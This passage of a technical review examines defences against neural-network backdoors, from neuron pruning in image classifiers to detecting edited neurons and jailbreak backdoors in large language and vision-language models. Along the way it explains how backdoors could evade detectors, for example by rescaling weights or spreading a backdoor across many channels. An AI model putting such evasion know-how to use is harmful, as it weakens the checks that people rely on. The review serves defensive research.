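| Optimised neuron pruning | effect of removal on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger | small clean set | no |
| Pre-activation entropy | whether a neuron's inputs fall into two groups | the poisoned training set | no |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | gap between stored statistics and those of clean images | small clean set | no |
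| Reconstructed trigger-activated change | smallest internal shift that moves all clean images into one class | small clean set | no |

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Wu and Wang's defence gives each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1, and training on the clean set then adjusts the masks while the weights stay fixed. With *m* for the masks, *w* for the weights, *b* for the biases and *n* for the number of neurons, the masks solve

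$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's own entry. The first term is the clean loss of the masked network. The second is its clean loss after the most harmful perturbation within the limit ε, so it is low only if the network stays accurate when its weights and biases shift. α sets the balance between the two terms. In the main experiments, α was 0.2 and ε was 0.4.

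Finding the inner maximum exactly would take too much computation, so for each batch of clean images, the procedure draws a random perturbation, moves it one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it to the budget. It then moves the masks one step in the direction that lowers the whole objective. After 2,000 rounds, masks below 0.2 become 0 and all others return to 1, so the surviving neurons keep their original weights. Many networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input and could cancel the perturbations, so in those networks the method perturbs and masks the normalisation's scale and shift instead.

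The example shows how this can separate T from D. On a clean non-target image T receives a weighted input of 10 and has a bias of −11. Under the perturbation used earlier, with its mask at *m*, the sum becomes

$$10(m+0.4)-11(0.6)=10m-2.6,$$

so T fires on clean images whenever *m* exceeds 0.26. Lowering the mask reduces the perturbed loss. The ordinary clean loss offers no resistance, because an unperturbed T is silent on clean images at any mask value. If D's weights are all zero, its mask affects neither term and stays at 1. H's mask cannot fall far, because real target images need H.

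Nothing pushes T's mask much below 0.26, because at that value T stops firing even under the perturbation. A threshold of 0.2 might therefore spare T, while 0.3 would remove it. On the four network designs that Wu and Wang tested, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave low attack success and high clean accuracy. Pruning a fixed share of neurons did not transfer as well between designs. ResNet-18 needed to lose about 5% of its neurons, but the smaller MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy when more than 5% were pruned.

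### Clean models are sensitive too

Wu and Wang searched for harmful perturbations in three ResNet-18 networks: one benign, one with a BadNets backdoor, and one with an input-aware backdoor, whose trigger changes from image to image. All three made more errors as the perturbation budget grew, but the backdoored networks made more than the benign one at every budget. Most of the backdoored networks' errors were images misclassified as the attacker's target class, although no image carried a trigger. The benign network's errors tended towards a different class.

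Sensitivity is therefore a matter of degree. The researchers describe the benign network as much less sensitive, but it still makes errors when perturbed, so a perturbation can expose weaknesses that nobody planted. They suspect that backdoored networks also contain sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor. The defence had to remove about 1% more of the neurons to disable a BadNets backdoor after a long optimisation than after a shorter one, perhaps because the longer optimisation had also given unrelated neurons small masks.

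A more thorough search for perturbations can also make the defence worse. Against the Blend attack with a perturbation budget ε of 0.4, a one-step search removed 233 neurons and left attack success at 0.5% and clean accuracy at 93.4%. A ten-step search removed 296 neurons but left attack success at 31.3%, with clean accuracy at 94.3%. The proposed explanation is that a strong perturbation makes too many neurons sensitive for the method to pick out the backdoored ones. With a budget of 0.1, the longer search helped, lowering attack success from 65.2% to 0.9%.

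Wu and Wang compared masks trained with and without perturbations, which bears directly on whether sensitivity adds anything to redundancy. For the masks without perturbations, they set α to 1, leaving only the clean loss. Pruning more than 5% of neurons with either set of masks disabled a BadNets backdoor. With the clean-loss masks, however, accuracy also began to fall sharply at that point, while the masks trained under perturbation preserved it. Both sets placed the backdoored neurons among the first to prune, but only the masks trained under perturbation separated them from neurons needed to classify clean images.

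The 2021 scores below come from ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, where the defender had 500 clean images. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.7% / 100% | 92.2% / 5.3% | 90.2% / 0.5% |
| Blend | 94.8% / 100% | 92.4% / 65.4% | 93.4% / 0.5% |
| Input-aware, one target class | 93.9% / 98.5% | 91.6% / 20.7% | 92.6% / 0.9% |
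| Input-aware, a target for every class | 94.1% / 92.9% | 92.3% / 32.4% | 92.8% / 0.9% |
| Clean-label | 93.8% / 99.9% | 91.9% / 3.4% | 92.7% / 4.0% |
| SIG | 93.6% / 94.3% | 91.6% / 0.3% | 93.4% / 0.3% |

The gain over fine-pruning is largest for Blend and the two input-aware attacks. It may not come from sensitivity alone, because adversarial neuron pruning works on every layer and fine-pruning works only on the last convolutional layer. The choice of layer can matter a lot. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second layer reduced attack success to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%, whereas removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.4% and clean accuracy at 92.5%.

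### A bound computed from the weights

Zheng and colleagues start from the observation that a small trigger has to produce a large effect. A channel that detects it should therefore be able to change a lot when the image changes a little. The exact channel Lipschitz constant is hard to calculate, but the weights give an upper bound. For channel *k* in layer *l*,

$$\text{Lip}\big(F_k^{(l)}\big)\le \|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

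Here σ(*W*⁽ⁱ⁾) is the largest factor by which layer *i* can stretch its input, and ‖*w*ₖ‖ is the corresponding factor for the channel's own filter. The product covers all earlier layers. ReLU does not increase the bound, because it never increases the distance between two values. The method treats a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as one layer. It also computes σ from a reshaped version of the filter's weights, an approximation that saves a lot of memory.

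All channels in a layer share the product over earlier layers, so comparing them requires only each filter's own σ(*W*ₖ). The defence prunes a channel if

$$\sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)>\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)},$$

where μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of these values within the layer. The only setting to choose is *u*, and the defender needs no images.

Zheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor and compared the bound with trigger-activated change, which can only be measured with the trigger. The two correlated strongly, and most channels with an extreme response to the trigger also had an abnormally high bound. This evidence for the method doesn't depend on any assumption about redundancy. A channel can have a large bound whether or not the network uses it on clean images, so the threshold may remove hybrid neurons as well as dormant ones.

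A threshold set relative to the layer can flag clean channels and miss backdoored ones. If the values in a clean network followed a normal distribution and *u* were 3, about 0.13% of them would exceed the threshold, or six or seven of ResNet-18's 4,810 channels. Now suppose a share *p* of a layer's channels have one high value and the rest share one low value. The high values then lie √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations above the mean, which exceeds 3 only if *p* is below 10%. A backdoor spread evenly over a tenth of the layer would therefore raise the threshold enough to escape detection.

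An attacker who can edit weights can also evade the comparison by halving a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights. This leaves the network's outputs unchanged but halves that channel's value in the comparison. It also makes some weights in the next layer's filters larger, though the attacker could spread these over many filters. The rescaling does not evade adversarial neuron pruning, because that method's perturbations are proportional to the existing weights.

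In the original tests, the method was competitive with defences that use clean data, but later benchmark results are much less favourable. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) calculates ratings from the public results of BackdoorBench, which runs many defences against the same attacks. The rating adds 1 to the fall in attack success, subtracts the fall in clean accuracy, and halves the result, counting any rise in either as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 50%.

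Over four attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned, channel Lipschitz pruning scored 53.4%, compared with 71.9% for fine-pruning and 94.7% for adversarial neuron pruning. That means its fall in attack success exceeded its fall in clean accuracy by only about 7 points on average. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it scored 46.5%, so clean accuracy fell more than attack success on average. These scores come from single training runs and one choice of *u*, and adversarial neuron pruning has an advantage in this benchmark that comes up again below. Still, a correlation in one BadNets network did not yield a reliable way to find backdoored channels under other attacks.

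### Large weights that clean images hardly use

Magnitude-based neuron pruning keeps the hypothesis that backdoored neurons are redundant but adds a second condition based on the size of their weights. Li and colleagues found that backdoored filters have large norms even though pruning them changes the loss on clean inputs only slightly. A dead filter with shrunken weights is equally redundant, but its norm is small.

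In network 1, this condition separates T from D if T's weights are large and D's are near zero. It fails in network 2 because H is a hybrid neuron and its large weights look justified. A benign filter can also show the same mismatch as T if the feature it detects is missing from the defender's images.

The defence uses three objectives based on the relation between weight norm and clean loss change. One exposes backdoor behaviour, one removes the filters responsible, and one preserves clean filters. The defence nearly eliminated most backdoors with little loss of clean accuracy, so a mismatch between weight norm and clean loss change is useful for choosing what to prune. These results don't measure how likely a filter with that mismatch is to be backdoored.

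Optimised neuron pruning, the method in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, does not assume that backdoored neurons are redundant. It represents the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and their connections as edges, and uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose which neurons to remove. It also reconstructs a trigger, so it can estimate both the clean loss change and the backdoor loss change. Of the approaches, this one most directly tests whether a neuron meets the definition of backdoored, provided that the reconstructed trigger acts on the same neurons as the real one.

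Reconstruction also brings back the problem of natural backdoors, because the trigger it finds may be one that nobody planted.

### Backdoors that survive weight pruning

Large weights also explain a result that seems to contradict fine-pruning. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a small subnetwork that can learn the task about as well as the whole. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) looked for such subnetworks in backdoored image classifiers by removing individual weights. Backdoor features survived this pruning better than benign features did. Some of the subnetworks kept nearly all of the backdoor, even though their accuracy on clean inputs was no better than chance.

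Fine-pruning, by contrast, often removed a backdoor while clean accuracy was still high. Weight pruning of this kind deletes the smallest individual weights first, whereas fine-pruning deletes whole channels, starting with those least active on clean inputs. If a channel has large weights but no clean input activates it, fine-pruning therefore deletes it early, while weight pruning leaves its connections until late.

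T is such a channel if its weights are larger than those of H, N1 and N2. Ranking by clean activation would then prune T first, alongside D. In the same network, ranking by weight size would prune T last, so the network would lose its ability to recognise target images while T still worked.

Task difficulty may also matter. Recognising one fixed pattern probably takes fewer weights than telling ten or a hundred classes apart, so a very sparse network may be able to do the first task but not the second. The result means that removing small weights to make a model faster is no substitute for a backdoor defence. *Quarantine* used the effect for defence by recovering the trigger from the isolated subnetwork, where little benign behaviour was left to interfere.

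### Pre-activation distributions

A neuron's pre-activation is its value before ReLU sets negative values to zero. Two neurons that both output zero may therefore have quite different pre-activations. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* uses these values in two defences, and the choice between them depends on what data the defender has.

If the defender has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images carry the trigger, the method examines each neuron's pre-activations over the whole set. A neuron that responds to the trigger should produce two groups of values, one for clean images and one for triggered ones, while an ordinary neuron's values should be closer to a single bell curve. The method rescales all the distributions to the same mean and variance, then computes the entropy of each, a measure of how spread out it is. A normal distribution has the highest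 entropy possible for its variance, so unusually low entropy makes a neuron suspect.

A defender who has only clean images can use batch normalisation statistics instead. During training, each normalisation layer stores a running mean and variance of the pre-activations, and if the training data was poisoned, these are computed partly from triggered images. The defender compares the stored values with those computed on the clean images and prunes neurons where the difference is unusually large.

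Suppose that a neuron's pre-activations on clean images have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the trigger adds 5. If 10% of the training images carry the trigger, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is

$$1+0.1\times0.9\times5^2=3.25.$$

The clean set gives about 0 and 1, so the neuron stands out. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the neuron is dormant on clean images, so a neuron like H in network 2 would stand out too, even though pruning it would reduce accuracy on those images.

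Benign neurons can produce the same signals. In a dataset where one image in ten shows a car, a neuron that detects cars may have two groups of values, and the entropy test would flag it even in a clean model. The comparison with stored statistics would not flag it if cars are as common in the clean set as in the training data, because both sets of statistics would then include the second group. That comparison produces false positives when the clean set differs from the training data in some other way, for instance if the defender's photographs are brighter or the training images were cropped and flipped.

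Rare benign features are less of a problem here than they are for clean loss change. If a feature adds 10 to the pre-activation in one training image per thousand, it raises the stored variance only to about 1.1. A variance estimated from 500 clean images is typically off by about 0.06 by chance, so the neuron would hardly stand out. But a backdoor planted with very few images is hard to detect for the same reason. Poisoning 0.1% of the training images with the trigger in the example raises the stored variance only from 1 to 1.02. A trigger that covers only a small patch is also harder to detect, because batch normalisation in a convolutional layer averages over positions as well as images.

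### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

All these defences try to find neurons that react to a trigger the defender doesn't have. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues report in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (November 2025) that the neuron scores of earlier methods often agree poorly with how much the trigger changes each neuron's activation (trigger-activated change). Their criticism covers fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning, channel Lipschitz pruning and two methods that find suspect neurons by making the network unlearn clean data.

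Poor agreement with trigger-activated change doesn't by itself mean that a method prunes the wrong neurons, because a neuron may respond strongly to the trigger without affecting the output for the target class. The measure also has two versions. Zheng and colleagues average the size of the change, so strong suppression and strong excitation both score high. Iwahana and colleagues average the signed change, so suppression scores negative.

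Instead of scoring neurons throughout the network, the 2025 method reconstructs the change in the last hidden layer, just before the final classification. Let *x̂*ᵢ be that layer's output for clean image *i*, and *w*ₖ the final weights for class *k*. For each class, the method finds the smallest single shift *s*ₖ that would make the network assign every clean image to that class:

$$\min_{s_k}\tfrac12\|s_k\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(s_k+\hat{x}_i)\ge 0\ \text{ for every }i\text{ and every }j\neq k.$$

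This is a standard optimisation problem, and it has one solution whenever a suitable shift exists. Only the hardest clean image to move matters for each rival class, so the number of conditions doesn't grow with the number of images.

A trigger small enough to escape notice should cause a small internal shift that is still large enough to move an image into the target class. Poisoning should also have moved that class's boundary closer to the clean images. A class that clean images can reach with an unusually small shift is therefore probably the attacker's target. The method then fine-tunes the network to label clean images correctly even after the shift. This doesn't require deciding which neurons to remove or assuming that benign inputs leave those neurons unused.

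In one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the calculated shift correlated strongly with the true trigger-activated change across neurons. This is evidence that the shift can serve as a proxy for the trigger's effect, but the correlation may not hold neuron by neuron in other networks. Iwahana and colleagues also report that their method removed backdoors better than earlier defences on three image datasets while keeping clean accuracy high.

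In the five-channel example, the clean image that is hardest to move into the target class scores −7, so the shift must add 7 to the score. The shortest such shift adds 1.75 to both H and T, subtracts 1.75 from both N1 and N2, and leaves D unchanged. The real trigger adds 12 to T in network 1 and 12 to H in network 2. The calculation gives the same answer for both networks because their clean outputs and final weights are identical. It correctly rules out D, but it flags the other four channels equally, although only one of them carries the backdoor in each network. Fine-tuning against the shift might still remove either backdoor, so a method can be a good defence without identifying the backdoored neuron.

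### Never-poisoned twins as a control

An accuracy loss after pruning is hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure does to a clean model. Xu and colleagues examined six papers that introduced standard defences or the benchmark, including those on fine-pruning and adversarial neuron pruning. None measured how much its defence degraded a model that had never been poisoned.

Their October 2026 comparison supplies that control. For each backdoored network, they trained a twin with the same recipe, training schedule and random seed, then applied the same defence to both. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins in that part of the study were trained on at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000. The researchers used a twin only if the trigger worked on it less than 5% of the time. In a separate check with no poisoned images, the measured harm from three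 other defences changed by at most 0.35 points.

In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, they planted BadNets backdoors in 14 ResNet-18 networks, with attack success of 96% to 97% before any defence. They then ran adversarial neuron pruning, allowing clean accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points. Pruning reduced attack success to 5% or less in only three networks. Attack success averaged 51% after pruning, and clean accuracy fell by 2.0 points. The limit may have been too strict, since pruning in the 2021 experiment with BadNets lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points.

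Xu and colleagues also give figures for removing a fixed 20% of neurons, about four times the share that the 2021 method removed from a ResNet-18 with a Blend backdoor. This disabled the backdoor in five of eight networks, with a loss of 7.7 points of clean accuracy, and destroyed two of the eight. These figures deserve less weight because they may come from an earlier version of their code, which also pruned a fixed share and contained several errors, including a misplaced α. That version had reduced some networks to 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. These networks passed the test for a successful defence because a network that can no longer classify its inputs rarely responds to a trigger either.

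On BackdoorBench, the method did much better at removing backdoors. It brought attack success to 5% or less in all eleven BadNets networks, but their average clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points, from 91.6% to 85.1%. The twins' accuracy fell by 2.5 points, from 93.7% to 91.2%. This difference may partly reflect how the benchmark sets the pruning threshold. It uses the threshold that gives the lowest attack success on triggered test images, which a real defender would not have, provided that accuracy stays within 10% of its original value. On a twin, attack success is already near zero, so the choice of threshold depends on random variation, and pruning often removes very little. The larger drop in the backdoored networks therefore doesn't show that the backdoor caused most of their accuracy loss.

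Xu and colleagues therefore reanalysed the saved results with a rule that a defender could follow, pruning as much as the same accuracy limit allows. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy on the twins and the number of backdoored networks in which attack success fell to 5% or less. The number of networks was the same under both rules for every attack.

| Attack | Loss on twins, threshold chosen with the trigger | Loss on twins, threshold chosen without it | Backdoors removed |
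|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.5 points | 6.4 points | 11 of 11 |
| WaNet | 1.8 points | 6.8 points | 8 of 8 |
| Blend | 3.9 points | 6.0 points | 6 of 8 |
| LF | 3.3 points | 5.2 points | 5 of 5 |
| FTrojanNN | 1.4 points | 5.8 points | 5 of 5 |
| Refool | 4.7 points | 6.2 points | 5 of 5 |
| BPP | 4.3 points | 6.6 points | 5 of 5 |

The last column is good evidence that testing neurons for sensitivity finds backdoored ones that testing for inactivity misses. Adversarial neuron pruning removed 21 of 23 backdoors planted by the Blend, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool attacks. Fine-pruning, fine-tuning and the related defence NAD were each tried on the same 23 networks, and together they succeeded once in 69 attempts.

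The accuracy losses on the twins are evidence against using sensitivity to identify backdoored neurons. Nobody had planted a working backdoor in these models, yet the defence removed enough useful neurons to lower accuracy by 5 to 7 points. Part of that loss comes from a rule that lets accuracy fall as far as the limit allows, and a more cautious defender would remove fewer neurons. But the two-point limit in the other experiments left most of the backdoors working, and a defender can't tell which limit is right without the trigger.

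## Does the inference hold in large language models?

The networks examined so far mostly choose among a fixed set of classes. A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each have an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream. Most work on dormant neurons in these models concerns the feed-forward part.

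### A gated neuron and its effect on the next token

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, a study from Microsoft, describe the kind of neuron that many recent models use. If *h* is the vector entering the feed-forward part, neuron *n* computes

$$a_n(h)=\text{silu}(w_n^g\cdot h)\,(w_n^u\cdot h),\qquad \text{silu}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and adds the vector *a*ₙ(*h*) *w*ₙᵈ to the block's output. Each neuron therefore has two vectors of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights. The first factor acts as a gate, and it is close to zero when *w*ₙᵍ·*h* is far below zero.

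Unlike a ReLU output, a closed gate's output is almost never exactly zero. At *z* = −10, silu gives about −0.0005. So a defender can't count zeros the way Hu and colleagues did in VGG-16. Even a tiny activation may matter if the outgoing weights are large. Liu and colleagues' argument that clean data cannot change a dormant neuron holds only approximately here, because the gradient becomes very small but not zero.

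Benign performance is harder to define too. Many requests have no single correct answer, and a change in one generated token can alter all the text after it. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after silencing neurons. If *p*(*t*) is the original probability of token *t* and *q*(*t*) the new one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

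The divergence is zero if the probabilities do not change. If the probability of one token falls from 90% to 88.6% and all the others rise in proportion, the divergence is about 0.001. This measure needs no labels, and it reflects changes in confidence even when the most likely token stays the same.

Zeng and colleagues call a set of neurons dormant if silencing the set keeps the average divergence on benign text below a chosen limit. Because this definition is based on the neurons' effect on predictions, dormant neurons are redundant in the terms used for image classifiers, but not necessarily inactive.

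### Redundant neurons in unedited models

Zeng and colleagues looked for such neurons by running unedited models on ordinary prompts and on records of AI agents at work. They scored each neuron in the last block by the largest contribution it made to the residual stream at any position. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which has over 12,000 neurons in that block, they measured these contributions at more than 2.5 million positions.

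They took the 256 neurons with the lowest scores as candidates and built a set from them. At each step they added the candidate that changed the next-token probabilities least when silenced together with those already in the set. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B and Qwen3.6-27B, silencing 128 neurons chosen this way kept the mean divergence on separate benign text below 0.001. Silencing the 128 candidates with the smallest contributions did substantially more harm.

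The size of a neuron's contribution doesn't show which tokens it favours or whether other neurons make a similar contribution, and both affect the result. Two neurons' contributions may cancel, so that silencing both changes nothing, or they may supply the same evidence, as N1 and N2 do in the five-channel example.

The 128 neurons are about 1% of Nemotron's last block. The block may have more redundant neurons, because Zeng and colleagues searched only 256 candidates to save computation. A defender who took redundancy as proof of a backdoor would flag at least 128 neurons in a model that nobody had edited, the same base-rate problem as in the hypothetical layer of 512 channels.

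A mean divergence of 0.001 can also hide harm concentrated at a few positions. It guarantees that silencing the neurons shifts at most 2.2 percentage points of probability between tokens on average. But the evaluation covered 20,000 positions, and the mean would be the same if the divergence were 1 at 20 of them and zero at the rest. At those 20, a token that had been almost certain could fall to a probability of 37%. Zeng and colleagues warn that a neuron can look dormant on short prompts and still respond to longer text or to an agent's work, so the benign text has to be broad.

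They also show that an attacker with access to the weights can put a backdoor in a few such neurons. The backdoored neurons are redundant on benign inputs because the attacker selected them for that property. The result is therefore weak evidence about which neurons would carry a backdoor learned from poisoned data.

### Finding the edited models

Zeng and colleagues' detector for these edits uses five features of the weights in the last feed-forward block, and one of those features also involves the output layer. It doesn't measure redundancy, and it needs no benign text or unedited copy of the model for comparison. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to these features from 151 checkpoints, or saved sets of model weights. They then tested it on 35 edited and 31 unedited checkpoints.

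| Feature | Edited checkpoints flagged | Unedited checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the product of a neuron's three weight-vector lengths is unusual for the layer | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Whether all three lengths rank near the top or bottom of the layer | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| Whether the two incoming vectors point the same way | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Whether the outgoing vector points towards one particular token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
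| Whether the outgoing vector is unusually long | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| All five together | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The first two features cover every neuron in the layer, and the other three cover only the neuron with the longest outgoing vector. Together, the five features flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and three of the 31 unedited ones. With so few unedited checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between 2% and 26%. If one checkpoint in a hundred were edited, more than 90% of flags would be false positives even at the measured rates.

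The random split also made the test easier. All the edited checkpoints came from three base models, so the training set contained close relatives of the test checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues note that they tested the detector only on this family of edits.

They also asked two language models to inspect checkpoints directly. GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 73% of the edited checkpoints, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56%. Each wrongly flagged at most 2% of the unedited checkpoints, although Astra gave no verdict on nearly all of them. In a separate exploratory audit, Claude Opus 5 examined an unedited Nemotron model and mistook an attention sink for tampering. Attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content, are common in ordinary language models, so an unusual activation doesn't prove an attack either.

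Neurons with little effect on benign predictions are natural candidates for pruning, but Zeng and colleagues caution that this low impact doesn't show that a particular pruning rule would remove the backdoor. One reason for doubt is that, in their own comparison, two methods for finding unimportant neurons chose different sets from the same candidates. Pruning the smallest weights might also miss the edited neurons, since unusually long outgoing vectors are one sign of them.

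Some pruning tests in language models address the original hypothesis less directly. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) uses a pruning method called Wanda as a defence and describes it as removing potentially dormant backdoor neurons. As configured there, Wanda deletes four of every eight neighbouring weights. This removes weights throughout the model instead of selecting inactive neurons, so the defence's success or failure would be little evidence about whether backdoor neurons are dormant.

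### Neurons that respond to a reconstructed trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, select neurons by how they respond to a trigger. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who described hybrid filters.) The backdoors in their experiments make a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

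The method first searches for a string of three tokens that makes the model treat harmful requests like benign ones. It then compares average activations on harmful requests that contain the string with those on normal requests, both benign and harmful. A neuron counts as "backdoor-critical" if its activation rises by more than a set amount and a set percentage or, in some cases, changes sign. The method multiplies the weights of these neurons by a small damping factor instead of deleting them.

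Li, Han and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 712 harmful requests. Damping about 0.1% of the neurons lowered average attack success from 65.18% to 2.90%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks. In the larger Llama-2-70B, attack success fell from 56.53% to 7.33%. A rival defence labelled "Pruning" left average attack success at 29.86%, but it is a model-compression method, so the figure doesn't measure how well fine-pruning works.

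The selection rule doesn't require a neuron to be redundant, and its main condition requires the neuron's average activation on normal requests to be above zero. Varying the damping factor suggests that the selected neurons weren't redundant, even though benign performance survived milder damping. When Li, Han and colleagues moved the factor close to zero, attack success stayed low, but scores for coding, conversation and following instructions collapsed. They conclude that strong damping suppresses neurons essential for reasoning and following instructions.

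At least some of the selected neurons therefore seem to matter for benign requests. They may be hybrid, but the experiment damped them all together, so some could have carried the backdoor and others the benign abilities. How much damping the models can tolerate is also unclear, because the paper gives the factor as 0.01 in its list of settings and as 0.1 in its discussion.

The word "neuron" also means something different here. The method examines the outputs of the feed-forward block's three weight matrices separately. Each output of the last matrix sums contributions from all the neurons in the block, so changing 0.1% of these outputs is not the same as changing 0.1% of the neurons that Zeng and colleagues counted.

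Most of the strings the search found were garbled and had no obvious relation to the real triggers, though they worked almost as well. The search adapts a technique for finding strings that make ordinary chat models answer harmful requests, so some of these strings may exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. If so, the defence might be acting on neurons that control whether the model refuses or answers, regardless of how the trigger affects them. That would explain why results were similar for the original triggers, whose average success rate after the defence was 2.52%. Running the same search on models without a backdoor would help test this.

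These averages also combine two kinds of backdoor. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit change weights directly, while VPI and SleeperAgent train the model on poisoned examples. A low average over all four can't show whether both kinds use the same sort of neuron.

Li, Han and colleagues measured activations in a Llama-2-7B model with a learned backdoor. In the first layer, harmful requests had similar activations with and without the trigger. By the last layer they examined, activations for triggered requests were closer to those for benign requests than to those for harmful requests without the trigger. The trigger may therefore work by making the model process a harmful request as it would a benign one. If so, much of the backdoor would depend on neurons the model needs for benign requests.

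### Directions instead of neurons

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* covers only backdoors that models learn during fine-tuning. Its models use a small network, called an adapter, to connect an image encoder to a language model. In the main experiments, the attacker trains only the adapter, on 3,000 examples, of which 10% to 30% contain the trigger.

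The method starts from the weight update, Δ*W*, which is the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. Each row of Δ*W* shows how training changed one neuron's incoming weights. The method breaks the update down into its strongest directions and compares these with the directions of an update from a short round of clean training. A direction counts as hijacked if it lies at more than 50° to those of the clean update. For a single hijacked direction *d*, a vector of length 1, the method replaces neuron *i*'s update δᵢ with

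$$\delta_i-(\delta_i\cdot d)\,d.$$

This removes only the part of the update that points along *d*, and every neuron keeps the rest of its weights. The defender needs the original weights, which are usually public, and a few dozen clean examples. Pruning instead deletes some neurons entirely and leaves the others unchanged.

Under all six attacks, most of the five strongest directions lay within 30° of the benign ones, while one was more than 70° away. Removing the hijacked directions reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 combinations of attack, model and task. When the same number of directions were instead removed at random from the ten strongest in one model, average attack success was between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. Models without a backdoor largely kept their performance when hijacked directions were removed.

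A direction can involve every neuron in a layer, but if δᵢ·*d* is near zero for all but a few neurons, the backdoor is still concentrated in those few. Fine-pruning results are therefore a useful second test. The table shows attack success after fine-pruning. Before any defence, it was between 82% and 100%. BadNet and TrojVLM add a visible patch to the image, and ISSBA hides a different pattern in each image. TrojVLM and VLOOD insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the paper's figures.

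| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, captions | Qwen3-VL, captions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | Qwen3-VL, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.6% | 96.9% | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| Blended | 86.9% | 55.1% | 97.9% | 62.5% |
| WaNet | 52.3% | 1.2% | 21.7% | 54.9% |
| ISSBA | 17.0% | 16.0% | 89.5% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 3.7% | 70.3% | 69.9% | 99.8% |
| VLOOD | 0.8% | 22.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Average after fine-pruning | 26.9% | 43.7% | 47.2% | 51.9% |
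| Average after fine-tuning alone | 82.6% | 51.2% | 95.6% | 16.9% |

Fine-pruning brought attack success to 5% or less in 8 of the 24 cases. Both defences used the same fine-tuning settings, so comparing the last two rows gives some idea of what pruning added. Pruning made a large difference in LLaVA-1.5. For example, the BadNet captioning attack had a success rate of 98.4% after fine-tuning alone, but 0.6% when pruning came before fine-tuning. Some of the backdoors in that model evidently depended on neurons with low activity on clean inputs.

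The same attack on Qwen3-VL survived fine-pruning almost intact. For questions, fine-tuning alone reduced attack success in that model more than fine-pruning did, but it also lowered clean accuracy from about 84% to between 9% and 65% under five of the six attacks. Whether a learned backdoor sits in neurons that are barely active on benign inputs seems to depend on the model as much as on the trigger.

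After fine-pruning, the update kept at least 93% of its strength, measured by squared size, along the hijacked directions. This suggests that those directions extended well beyond the quietest neurons, since deleting these neurons should otherwise have removed more. The training afterwards could have added some back, however. Strength along the hijacked directions is also an imperfect measure of a working backdoor, because fine-pruning disabled several attacks while leaving the directions in place. In such cases, fine-pruned models regained high attack success with as few as 50 new poisoned examples, while models without the hijacked directions recovered it much more slowly.

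Attack success was low when only the hijacked directions of the update were kept, so they were not a separate backdoor circuit either. The backdoor also needed changes that training had made for the ordinary task. For WaNet and ISSBA, removing the directions most similar to benign training also reduced attack success to 0%, but it lowered the caption-quality score by about 11 points. Removing the hijacked directions barely lowered that score or raised it. These two backdoors therefore depended on parts of the update that clean captions also needed, much as a backdoor can depend on a hybrid neuron.

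Most of this evidence comes from the adapter, not the language model's own neurons. The paper also tested two attacks that trained all 7 billion parameters of a LLaVA model, and removing the hijacked directions lowered their success from 100% to 0%. The method therefore worked when training included the language model, but these results don't show how much of each backdoor was in the language model itself.

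### Backdoors learned in pre-training

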